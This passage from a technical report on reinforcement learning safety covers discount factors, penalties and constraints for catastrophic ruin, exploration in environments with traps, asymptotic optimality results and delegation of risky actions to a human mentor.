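Fedus and colleagues built a hyperbolic agent by learning values for several exponential discount factors and combining them with fixed weights. Their agent restarts its discounting at every step, so it is time-inconsistent. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) instead set the weights once, at the start of each episode, and let the policy depend on how much time has passed. As the episode goes on, the higher discount factors count for relatively more, much as the surviving robot's beliefs shift towards lower hazards.

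The method can also handle risk aversion. The agent learns the whole probability distribution of its total reward, rather than just the average, and tracks the reward it has collected so far. It can then maximise a measure that penalises uncertain outcomes.

Moghimi and colleagues use a small example to separate the effects of time and risk. An agent on an 8-by-8 grid commits to one of six targets, some near and some far, with payoffs that range from a guaranteed 20 to an even chance of 70 or nothing. They combine three levels of risk aversion with two discount functions, exponential with γ = 0.8 and hyperbolic with weights 1/(1+k). The agent chooses a different target under each of the six combinations. Switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting moves the risk-neutral agent to a nearer target and both risk-averse agents to a farther one. Hyperbolic weights fall faster than exponential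 ones over the first few steps and more slowly after that, so hyperbolic discounting can make an agent more or less patient, depending on which options it is comparing.

In a second test, an investor chooses among 15 portfolios and can spend money on one goal halfway through or a more expensive one at the end. When the later goal is worth twice as much, a risk-neutral hyperbolic investor is much more likely to pay for the early goal than an exponential one. The difference is smaller for risk-averse investors, who tend to secure a goal as soon as they can. Moghimi and colleagues call this a preference reversal, although their investor makes a plan at the start and never revises it.

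The largest test used 50 Atari video games. The time-consistent agent scored higher than an inconsistent version with the same hyperbolic weights in 39 games, with a mean improvement of about 40% and a median of 18%. It kept a considerable advantage when the inconsistent agent could also see the time, which suggests that consistency itself helped. Each result is an average of only three training runs of 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual length. The experiments don't test how the agents handle permanent ruin, because a mistake in one episode has no effect on the next.

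Moghimi and colleagues prove that, for smooth utility functions and discount weights with a finite sum, a risk-averse agent's choices approach those of a risk-neutral agent as time goes on. The discounted amounts at stake become small, and over small amounts a smooth utility curve is almost a straight line. Pitera and Stettner describe the same effect for exponential discounting, where the agent's risk aversion after n steps is multiplied by γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, only 5% of it is left after 300 steps, so it adds little protection against catastrophic risks the agent faces late. It also adds little when a choice made today leads to ruin much later, because discounting shrinks the loss before the utility function applies to it.

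## How reward scales, penalties and constraints change the price of ruin

A designer who wants the robot to take fewer risks can raise γ. The designer can also change the rewards before and after ruin, since the acceptance threshold depends on them too, or leave the rewards alone and put a separate limit on risk.

### Where zero lies

So far, the robot has received a reward of at least 0.8 per trip while working and 0 in the ditch. Suppose the designer subtracts 1 from the reward for every trip but leaves the ditch at 0. The usual route now gives −0.2 and the shortcut 0, so the ditch is better than the usual route. If the shortcut is open for only one trip, the robot takes it whatever the risk of an accident, and a higher risk makes the shortcut more attractive.

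*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) found the same reversal in AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment. The paper treats death as a permanent state where the reward is always 0. If all other rewards are positive, the agent tries to stay alive, and if they are all negative, it seeks death. Leike's observation that shifting the rewards doesn't change the best policies therefore holds only if the reward after ruin shifts too.

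In a process that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to the value of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. If the process can end, the agent collects the constant only until then, so a positive constant favours policies that survive longer. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in normalised utility, the constant adds exactly c times the probability that the process is still running at a random step, where step n has probability (1−γ)γⁿ of being drawn. If the designer adds 1 to the reward for every trip but leaves the ditch at 0, the robot's threshold at γ = 0.99 falls from 0.25% to 0.11%.

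Milosevic and colleagues use this bonus to teach simulated humanoids to walk. The reward is 1 minus muscle effort. Each breach of an operating limit, such as too much force on a joint, shrinks the weight of the current reward and all later ones, as if the walk might have ended there. Without the 1, breaching the limits would raise the humanoid's total reward, because later effort would count for less. With the 1 included, the most complex model, with 90 muscles, learned to walk about as naturally as it did with a specialised method. Both methods peaked at 62% to 65% agreement with measured human gait, the new one after 21 million simulated steps and the specialised one after 90 million.

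Robot simulators often add a constant reward, known as an alive bonus, for each step the robot goes without failing. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, removed it from their test tasks because it would have built some of the safety they wanted to test into the reward.

### A penalty for ruin

The designer can also make the ditch pay less than 0. If it pays −C per trip, ruin costs the robot r + C per trip instead of r, and the threshold for the one-off shortcut becomes

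p* = (1−γ)g / (γ(r + C))

For the permanent upgrade, the same change turns g/(r + g) into g/(r + g + C). With r = 0.8, g = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the robot accepts these risks:

| Penalty C per trip | One-off shortcut | Permanent upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 396 | 1 in 5 |
| 1 | 1 in 891 | 1 in 10 |
| 100 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 505 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| 2 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million |

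The last column shows an advantage of penalties over raising γ. A penalty lowers the threshold for the permanent upgrade because it increases only the loss, while raising γ doesn't lower the threshold.

A designer could also reach one in a billion for the shortcut by raising γ, but the effective horizon would have to be about 250 million trips. A penalty of two million per trip seems easier to arrange but distorts the reward scale. Rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 again puts the ditch at 0 and both the usual route and the shortcut very close to 1, only one ten-millionth apart. An agent that knows its environment exactly can still tell the two routes apart, but this will be much harder for an agent that estimates values from noisy experience.

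In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, to train a simulated drone to avoid obstacles, with penalties for collisions and near misses. When they increased the penalties, training became unstable.

### When ruin becomes unavoidable before it happens

A penalty also has to make up for delay. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that hasn't yet hit a pedestrian but is too close to stop, so no action can prevent the collision. They assume that chance plays no part and that ruin arrives at most D steps after it becomes unavoidable. Once ruin arrives, the agent gets −C at every step.

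The size of the penalty follows from the worst case. An agent that has made ruin unavoidable can earn at most the highest reward, r_max, for D steps before the penalty starts. Its normalised utility is then

(1−γᴰ) r_max − γᴰC

An agent that stays safe earns at least the lowest ordinary reward, r_min, at every step, so its normalised utility is at least r_min. Staying safe is therefore always better if

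C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴰ − r_max

When ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is 1/γᴰ − 1. It comes to:

| Discount factor γ | D = 10 | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 38,000 | about 6 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 1.7 | 23,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.7 |

The penalty needed to deter a gamble depends on how long ruin is delayed relative to the agent's effective horizon. If the two are equal, a penalty of about 1.7 is enough, but if the delay is ten times the horizon, the penalty has to be in the tens of thousands. Some training set-ups clip rewards at −1 to keep learning stable. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of that size is guaranteed to deter the gamble only for delays of up to 68 steps, just short of the point where a reward is discounted to half its value.

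The guarantee covers every pattern of ordinary rewards, so a particular problem may need a much smaller penalty. If the robot gains 0.2 once and corrosion is certain to stop it 1,000 trips later, a penalty of about 46 is enough to make it refuse.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated robots, with γ = 0.99 and a lookahead of 10 steps. Their agent learns a model of its environment, simulates short continuations of its past experience, and penalises those that end in a fall. Over five training runs per task, it earned rewards similar to or higher than those of several other safe-learning methods, with a fraction of their safety violations. Larger fixed penalties reduced violations but slowed learning.

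Their proof for a learned model requires the agent to plan for the worst outcome possible under the model. In the experiments, they averaged over several models instead, because planning for the worst made the agent too cautious to explore.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a related theorem for a penalty that the agent receives once, at the moment of failure. The theorem also assumes that there is no randomness and that there is a maximum time between failure becoming unavoidable and failure itself. Under these assumptions, any penalty above some finite size makes the agent avoid failure whenever it can, and the agent still collects as much reward as the best policy that never fails. The penalty doesn't distort its other choices, because an agent that never fails never incurs it.

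The penalty in their formula also grows exponentially with the delay. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a delay of 100 steps, the penalty is at most 177. A single penalty of 177 is equivalent to a penalty of 1.77 at every step from then on, which is close to what Thomas and colleagues require.

The penalty needed to prevent ruin also depends on the ordinary rewards. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. If it earns a reward only for resting at its target position, any penalty above zero is enough, because a doomed satellite can't earn that reward. If it earns 1 whenever it is near the target distance, at any speed, it can collect rewards on its way to a crash, and the penalty has to be 111.

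In another example, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per second until it reaches the far end. It can also fall off, earning 1 per second during the one-second drop to the floor. With the paper's numbers, the smallest penalty that keeps the robot from choosing to fall is about 16 for an effective horizon of 0.3 seconds and 4.3 for one of 2 seconds. It then rises towards 6 as the horizon grows, because a longer horizon gives more weight to the losses along the shelf as well as to the penalty. A longer horizon can therefore make ruin more attractive when ordinary rewards are negative.

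Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earliest sign of unavoidable failure. For the corroding robot, that means penalising the first rust instead of the breakdown 1,000 trips later, which removes the delay from the calculation. This approach requires a sensor that can detect rust and someone who knows that rust leads to breakdown.

### When chance plays a part

These guarantees don't carry over directly to random environments. Suppose corrosion takes 1,000 trips to stop the robot, γ is 0.99 and the penalty is 23,000, as the formula requires. The robot refuses the salt-water shortcut if corrosion is certain, but takes it if the probability of corrosion is below 0.2%. For other delays, the threshold is between 0.2% and 0.25% when the penalty is set by the same formula. The formula's penalty cancels the effect of the delay, but the agent still weighs a small chance of ruin against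 a gain.

If a completely safe option exists and the smallest nonzero risk is known, a large enough finite penalty will solve the problem. For a risk of one in a billion, the penalty needed is two million if ruin comes on the next trip and about 46 billion if it takes 1,000 trips. No single penalty works for every risk, for the same reason that no single γ does.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random environments. They call an action unsafe if it leads to ruin with probability at least p even when the agent does its best afterwards, and they assume that ruin follows an unsafe action within D steps with probability at least q. Their formula for the penalty requires qγᴰ to be larger than p, but they also state that q can't exceed p, so the requirement can never hold. The approach can still work if there is a clear gap between the risks of safe and unsafe actions. For example,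 if every action is either perfectly safe or at least 50% likely to cause ruin soon, p can be 10% and q 50%. The approach can't enforce an exact limit on risk when some actions are just above the limit and others just below it.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) studies random environments from the start. It defines a safe policy as one with the lowest achievable probability of ruin, which may be well above zero. Its tasks always end and have no discounting. It proves that a policy is safe if the penalty exceeds the range of the rewards multiplied by the longest expected duration of the task and divided by the environment's "controllability". Controllability is roughly the smallest difference between two policies in the probability of ending safely. As this difference shrinks, the required penalty grows without limit, just as it does for the robot when p shrinks.

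The theorem's formula gives a penalty that is large enough to produce safe policies, but not always the smallest one that does. The theorem also states that any smaller penalty leads to unsafe policies, but this is false in the paper's own example, a chain of four states, where a smaller penalty still produces safe policies when the outcomes are almost random.

Calculating the penalty this way requires knowing the environment, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate the penalty. The agent keeps track of the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty whenever it enters an unsafe state. They tested this in a small grid world with lava, using three different probabilities that a random move would replace the agent's own. At higher probabilities, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer routes around the lava. Its failure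 rate still rose, because it started next to the lava and a random move could put it in the lava whatever action it chose.

In a harder simulation, a robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, and any collision ended the episode. Over 10 training runs, the learned penalty led to far fewer failures than three standard methods, two of which used explicit safety limits, but the robot earned less reward. The method adjusts the penalty by entering unsafe states, so it suits simulations that can restart after each failure and is of little use for a robot that cannot recover from one.

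Discounting causes a further problem when no option is completely safe. Suppose the robot must choose between two routes. The first has a 1% chance of putting it in the ditch on the next trip and is safe after that. The second is certain to stop it by corrosion after 500 trips. At γ = 0.99, the discounted probability of ruin is 0.99% for the first route and 0.66% for the second, so the robot chooses certain corrosion. A larger penalty doesn't change this choice, because it multiplies both figures. Only the discount factor determines how much early ruin counts relative to late ruin. At γ = 0.999, the robot chooses the first route.

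Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to random environments in which the agent can avoid failure whatever happens. Where it can't, they suggest limiting the probability of failure instead.

### Limits instead of penalties

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, a cost, to the usual model. The agent maximises its reward but may use only policies whose expected cost stays below a fixed limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common kinds of limit. The most popular one caps the discounted sum of costs, using its own discount factor, β. If a policy breaks the limit, no reward can compensate. With a 1% limit on the probability of ruin, the robot refuses the permanent upgrade when its risk of ruin is 19%, however large the reward.

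Many algorithms enforce a limit on cost by subtracting the cost from the reward, with a weight that rises while the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. But a fixed penalty can't always reproduce the effect of a limit. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the best policy within the limit takes a fatal action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the agent always takes the fatal action, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, both actions are worth the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer failing 10% of the time to failing always or never.

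A limit on expected discounted cost can allow certain ruin if the ruin comes late enough. Suppose ruin has a one-time cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01. With β = 0.99, a policy that is certain to ruin the agent after 459 steps meets this limit. If the robot takes the ditch shortcut with p = 0.1% on every trip, its expected discounted cost is only 0.09, although it is certain to end up in the ditch eventually. Milosevic and colleagues' survival limit has the same weakness. It requires the process to survive until a random step, and early steps are the most likely to be drawn. At γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to ruin the agent after 459 steps therefore meets a 99% survival requirement.

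Some methods discount safety costs much more steeply. When Thomas and colleagues tuned several existing methods for comparison, they tried safety discount factors of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and chose 0.5 or 0.6. For the hopping robot, they used 0.6 with a risk limit of 0.3. A fall that is certain to happen in three steps then counts as a risk of 0.6³, or about 0.22, which is within the limit. If the method checks the risk at every step, the risk will exceed the limit one step later, but by then the robot may be unable to prevent the fall.

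Setting β to 1 removes this problem in episodes of fixed length. Wachi and colleagues show that the expected number of violations in an episode is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so limiting the expected number also limits the probability. That limit can be much stricter than necessary, because an episode with 50 violations counts 50 times. If ruin can happen only once and counts as one violation, the expected number equals the probability.

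A lifetime limit on the probability of ruin caps the number of times the robot can take the shortcut. With p = 0.1% and a limit of 1%, it can take the shortcut ten times and must then stop. It has to keep count because the road looks the same after ten safe returns as it did before the first trip.

Mestres and colleagues calculate how much discounting can weaken such a limit. Their humanoid robot makes 50 decisions per second in 10-second episodes of 500 steps. A cost limit that would keep the probability of any violation below 1% without discounting guarantees only that it stays below 1.3% at a discount factor of 0.999, and below about 30% at 0.99. The designer can restore the 1% guarantee by making the limit 1.3 times tighter in the first case and about 30 times tighter in the second.

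Their algorithm estimates how each policy update would affect reward and safety. Among the updates that limit the estimated violation, it picks the one closest to the update that would most improve the reward. They trained a humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to avoid obstacles, with five training runs for each task. The algorithm violated the safety conditions much less often than plain PPO and earned similar rewards. PPO with a penalty did about as well on the squatting task, but only with the right penalty, which varied considerably between tasks.

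Mestres and colleagues also tried to limit the probability of a violation directly, but this tended to stall learning, possibly because each episode gives only one yes-or-no signal. The reported results therefore use a smoothed, discounted cost. The experiments also don't meet some conditions of the proofs, such as the required number of trial runs per update, so the proofs don't guarantee the low violation rates. Those rates are still evidence that the method works on these robots.

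Even without discounting, a limit on the average cost can hide bad episodes behind good ones. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, give their agent a running total of its costs and penalise only the part that exceeds its budget. They tested this on a simulated car that has to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a budget of 25 per episode. Each version had five training runs and 1,000 test episodes per run:

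| What the agent limits | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Cost above the budget | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Cost above the budget, trained for this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

The first version met its limit on average but exceeded it in more than a third of the episodes, often by a wide margin. The second reduced this to about one in eleven and lost only 2% of the reward. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also tried a running total that takes discounting into account, which performed substantially worse. Such a total has to grow at every step to stay comparable with later, discounted costs, so a small early cost becomes a very large number by the end of the episode.

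## What learning adds when some mistakes are final

The robot at the ditch knew the chance of an accident and the reward for each route. A learning agent starts without most of this information and has to get it by trying things. What it learns can raise its reward for the rest of its run, so a more patient agent has more reason to experiment, sometimes even when the experiment could ruin it.

### Information as an investment

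*Why wait?* (2026) treats exploration as an investment. A safe action gives a known reward, say 0.8. A risky action gives 1 every time if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and a single try reveals which. If the chance that it is good is 2%, trying it lowers the expected reward at that step from 0.8 to 0.02, a loss of 0.78. In return, the agent has a 2% chance of gaining 0.2 at every later step, which is worth 0.004 per step. The try is worthwhile only if the later steps add up to more than 195 after discounting, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.995. *Why wait?* concludes that impatience suppresses exploration and lowers lifetime rewards, a link that researchers have also observed in human choices.

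A bad action in this problem wastes one step and does no other harm. Now suppose the robot comes across an unmarked track that might be a trap. Exploring the track takes one trip and earns nothing, so it costs the usual 0.8. With probability 2%, the robot discovers a better route that pays 1 on every later trip. With probability 0.1%, it is ruined. Otherwise it returns and carries on as before. Exploring is the better choice when

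γ/(1−γ) × (0.02 × 0.2 − 0.001 × 0.8) > 0.8

The bracket is the expected change in reward on each later trip, a gain of 0.004 minus a loss of 0.0008, or 0.0032. At that rate, it takes the equivalent of 250 undiscounted later trips to make up for the lost one, so γ has to be above about 0.996. At γ = 0.99, all the later trips together are worth only 99 undiscounted trips, so the robot declines. At γ = 0.999 they are worth 999, so it accepts.

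Patience has the opposite effect at the ditch. The table compares the highest risk of ruin that the robot accepts in the two cases:

| Discount factor γ | One-off shortcut past the ditch | Unmarked track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.25% | refuses even if there is no risk |
| 0.999 | 0.025% | 0.40% |
| 0.9999 | 0.0025% | 0.49% |

At the ditch, the gain comes now and the loss comes later, so a higher γ makes the loss count for more. On the track, the cost comes now, while the possible gain and the possible ruin both last forever. A higher γ makes the cost less important and leaves the balance between the gain and the ruin unchanged. The threshold therefore rises towards 0.5%, the point where the expected permanent loss equals the expected permanent gain. Above that, the robot refuses at every γ. (A decision-maker who plans for the worst possible discovery behaves differently, and in *Robust Contracts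 with Exploration* (2022) exploring has no value to such a decision-maker in the limit of extreme patience.)

If there are endless new tracks with the same odds, the minimum γ for exploring stays at about 0.996. A robot with a higher γ keeps exploring until it finds a better route or is ruined. This takes about 48 tries on average, and the robot is ruined one time in 21. A robot with γ = 0.99 never explores, so it avoids this risk.

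### Heaven or Hell

The robot could make this calculation because it had a probability for each outcome. Theorists often want a guarantee of low regret in every environment the agent might face, without relying on such probabilities. The "Heaven or Hell" problem from the start of the report rules out such a guarantee, because any algorithm has a regret of at least one half in one of the problem's two environments.

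Adding a safe action doesn't restore the guarantee. Suppose the robot can earn 0.8 forever on its usual route, while the untried track leads immediately to either 1 forever or 0 forever. Its regret is 0.2 if it never tries a track that leads to 1, and 0.8 if it immediately tries one that leads to 0. The robot minimizes its worst-case regret by trying the track at once with probability 20% and otherwise never trying it, which gives a regret of 0.16 in both environments. Trying it later only changes the mixture of the same two losses, so no algorithm can guarantee a regret below 0.16, whatever γ is.

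*Learning When Not to Learn* proves a similar result for an agent that faces a new situation at each step and can either act or abstain. Abstaining earns 0. Acting may earn 1, or it may lose an amount that grows with how unfamiliar the situation is. If every situation is very unfamiliar, an agent that always abstains may miss a reward of 1 at every step, but a single action may lose an amount proportional to the length of the run. The paper's algorithm still learns safely when situations come from a fixed distribution, similar situations have similar rewards, and it has a policy that already works in familiar situations.

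### Assumptions that remove the problem

Plaut and colleagues classify the assumptions that theorists use to get around Heaven or Hell. Most theorists assume that the agent can make up for any error. Some give it prior knowledge, such as exactly which actions cause a catastrophe, and a few let it ask a mentor.

A designer can ensure this by resetting the agent regularly, so that it loses no more than the rest of one episode in the ditch, or by requiring that the agent can get from any state to any other. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, explains a closely related condition, ergodicity, as the absence of traps. These assumptions are reasonable for a simulator that can restart after a crash, but for a robot that nobody will retrieve, they assume away the loss the designer was worried about.

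Leike uses a condition called recoverability, which depends on the discount function. It compares an agent that has always followed the best policy with one that behaves as badly as possible for a while and then switches to the best policy. The environment is recoverable if the difference in their prospects at the switch shrinks to zero as the switch comes later. At γ = 0.99, an agent can lose up to 5% of normalised utility from a five-step setback, whether it switches at step 10 or step one million. Because this loss doesn't shrink, an environment without traps can fail the condition when γ is constant. If the agent's horizon grows with age, the five steps matter less and less, and the condition holds.

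Leike measures regret without discounting, and by that measure even the best discounted policy can do badly when the environment isn't recoverable. A robot that takes a shortcut within its threshold on every trip has no discounted regret, but once it is in the ditch, it falls another 0.8 behind a cautious robot each trip.

Other researchers allow traps but compare the agent only with the best it can still do from its current state. Asymptotic optimality, a standard goal for agents in very general environments, uses this comparison.

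### Asymptotic optimality and the length of the horizon

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) considers every environment that a deterministic computer program could generate. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its future discounted reward and the most any policy could get from the same position shrinks to zero over time. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over its life so far shrinks to zero in every such environment. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent counts as optimal once it has entered an inescapable "hell", and they think this is probably unavoidable for learning in environments with traps.

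With so many possible environments, the agent can never safely stop exploring, because the world may change after its last test. In one proof, the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterward a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever. At γ = 0.99, the run needs about 29 steps, which carry a quarter of the total discount weight. The agent never chooses "down" for that long after the change, so it never discovers the reward, and its value stays at least 1/4 below the optimum.

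Weak asymptotic optimality allows long tests if they take up a vanishing share of the agent's time. The discount function determines whether tests can be long enough and still meet this condition. With a constant γ, how long a test must be doesn't depend on the agent's age. Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that starts a burst of random actions at step k with probability 1/k and continues it for about log k steps. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon but take up a shrinking share of the agent's time. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, although no computer could run it exactly.

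If step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)) instead, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. At step 1,000, half of the remaining weight lies beyond step 2,000, so a test has to last about 1,000 steps. At step one million, it has to last about a million. Every test then takes up a fixed share of the agent's life so far, so the average gap can't shrink to zero. This more far-sighted agent therefore can't have the guarantee that is possible for an agent with a fixed horizon.

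Leike points out that these impossibility results apply only to deterministic policies. Thompson sampling avoids them by drawing one environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, acting for a while as if it were true, and then drawing again. Leike proves that under this method the expected gap shrinks to zero, whatever the discount function.

The unmarked track shows why this can be dangerous. The robot explores the track whenever it draws the environment in which the track leads to a better route. Each draw has a 2% chance of picking that environment, so the robot explores the track after about 50 draws on average. The chance of ruin doesn't affect this, because the robot acts on one possibility at a time. It would explore the track just as soon if it thought ruin was 25 times as likely as success.

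### Destroyed or incapacitated

In 2016, Leike concluded that an agent in an environment with traps either gets caught in one or isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove a general version in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). Their agent has to allow for every computable environment, including random ones, and is never reset. They also assume "No Heaven", meaning that the agent's prospects in the true environment never approach a constant reward of 1.

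Under these conditions, they prove that any given event will, with probability 1, either happen to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or eventually become inaccessible to it. An event is inaccessible if the agent no longer gets recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated. Destruction could mean ruin, for example, where all later rewards are 0.

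The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every plan it repeatedly has the opportunity to try. Suppose it stops trying one of them. There is another environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which trying the plan once more brings maximal reward forever. The agent behaves the same way in both environments, so in the second one it never collects that reward and its gap never closes, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. The plans it must keep trying include those that might destroy it. If a plan has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries and a 0.0045% chance of surviving 10,000.

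The result is slightly weaker for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent. The event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, in which case opportunities for it may continue but become ever rarer. Both theorems assume only that the discount function's total weight is finite, so changing γ does not avoid either result. For the known asymptotically optimal agents, the same outcome holds even without the No Heaven assumption.

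The theorems don't specify how soon this happens, and incapacitation covers very different outcomes. A robot that permanently fences off every danger can no longer destroy itself, so it counts as incapacitated even though it may be working well. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. They compare this to mental hospitals, where even a pen can give a patient the means of suicide.

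One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from a great enough height. It bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous, but he thought flying very unlikely and never made the jump that an asymptotically optimal agent would have to make.

### An agent that stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each environment it considers possible, and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. It follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward across these environments. That expected reward already includes the value of information, as in the robot's calculation for the unmarked track, so the agent doesn't have to try everything. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI, an agent of this kind, isn't asymptotically optimal, because at some point it may decide that what it has is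 good enough and stop exploring.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to that date never coming and 1/4 to it having already come, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later dates. Trying the second action immediately, and returning to the first if the reward is 0, has an expected utility of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores.

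Suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0. The chance that the date will ever come is now 1 in 103. Another try would have an expected utility of at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the date is step 200, the agent will earn half of what it could have earned from then on.

A more patient agent explores for longer, but it still stops eventually. Once the agent is about one effective horizon old, a failed try ends its exploration for good. It reaches that age around step 10 at γ = 0.9, step 100 at 0.99 and step 1,000 at 0.999. Nothing in this example is dangerous, and a risk of ruin would make the agent stop sooner. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring, given what happens to agents that never stop.

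### How much depends on the prior

A Bayes-optimal agent is only as careful as its prior makes it. With γ = 0.999, the robot explores the unmarked track if it thinks the chance of ruin is 0.1%, but not if it thinks the chance is 0.5%. Before anyone has been down the track, the robot may have little evidence for either figure.

Leike shows how badly this can go using what he calls a dogmatic prior, which can be built around any routine that a computer can carry out. An agent with this prior might be 90% sure that departing from the routine leads to a reward of 0 forever. It then never departs as long as it expects the routine to earn more than 0.1 on the normalised scale. It also never finds out whether the danger is real, because following the routine produces the same observations either way. In one of Leike's examples, such an agent predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly,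 which is worse than guessing at random.

The agent in this example is too cautious, but the same routine could also produce a reckless one. Leike proves that a Bayes-optimal agent with a bad enough prior can perform almost as badly as any agent could, when performance is averaged under a different prior.

A dogmatic prior can have this effect even if the agent knows there are no traps. At γ = 0.99, a thousand steps without reward deter an agent almost as much as ruin does, because only 0.004% of the discount weight lies beyond them. An agent that expects such a setback from trying something new can therefore never try it, even though it knows it would recover. If its horizon keeps growing, a thousand steps without reward eventually become a small loss relative to the value of the information. Leike cites a proof by Hutter that a Bayes-optimal agent with a growing horizon learns to act optimally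 in every ergodic environment with finitely many states.

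## Asking a human before a risky step

A robot that can't tell whether a track is a trap could ask someone who knows the area. In the usual formal version, the agent can take each step itself or delegate it to a mentor, who chooses the action instead. The agent then sees the mentor's choice and its result. One delegated step solves Heaven or Hell, because a mentor who knows the way takes the good action, which reveals which environment the agent is in. In a larger world, the agent needs a rule for when to ask, because the mentor's time is limited and the mentor may earn much less reward than the agent could.

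### Kosoy's algorithm

Kosoy calls this setup delegative reinforcement learning. It is meant for tasks such as surgery or controlling a spaceship, where simulations leave out too much for the agent to learn safely in one. People know which steps are dangerous in such tasks but often can't write that knowledge down as a formula.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, all equally likely. Each describes both the environment and the mentor, including how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state. The agent then works through time in intervals:

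1. At the start of an interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans the best long-term policy for it.
2. At each step, it checks the planned action against every hypothesis still on the list. If the mentor would never take that action according to even one of them, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
3. It updates its beliefs, using the mentor's choice as evidence if it delegated.
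4. It removes every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a cutoff. If that includes the one it was following, it spends the rest of the interval on any action that passes the check, and delegates when there is none.

Drawing a hypothesis at random is Thompson sampling. On its own, this method would send the robot down the unmarked track however likely ruin was, but the check prevents that. Kosoy assumes that the mentor never enters a trap, so an action the mentor might take under a hypothesis is safe if that hypothesis is true. An action that passes the check under every hypothesis is therefore safe, provided the true hypothesis is still on the list.

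The cutoff lets the agent take what Kosoy calls "calculated risks", meaning that it may act even though the action is a trap under some very unlikely hypothesis. But the cutoff may also cause the agent to remove the true hypothesis. With N hypotheses, the probability of this is at most N−1 times the cutoff.

The mentor must avoid traps, but otherwise it only has to take a long-run optimal action with probability above some fixed ε in every state. Suppose Kosoy's two-state trap example also has an idle action, which earns no reward and leaves the state unchanged, and the mentor idles 99% of the time. The agent delegates until the mentor does something else, which takes 100 steps on average. The wait reduces normalised utility by about 0.50 at γ = 0.99, 0.09 at 0.999 and 0.01 at 0.9999, so a patient agent loses little even if the mentor is rarely helpful.

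Kosoy's limit on regret adds up the losses from discarding the true hypothesis, changing plans between intervals, following a false hypothesis for a while, and delegating to a mentor who acts badly. A lower cutoff reduces the first loss and longer intervals reduce the second, but both changes raise the limits on the other two. The four balance when the cutoff shrinks like (1−γ)^(1/4) and the intervals lengthen like (1−γ)^(−1/4). This gives the limit on regret mentioned earlier, of order (1−γ)^(1/4), and with high probability the number of delegations is at most of order (1−γ)^(−1/4). If the effective horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the limit on the number of delegations rises tenfold, but as a share of the horizon it falls to a thousandth of its former value.

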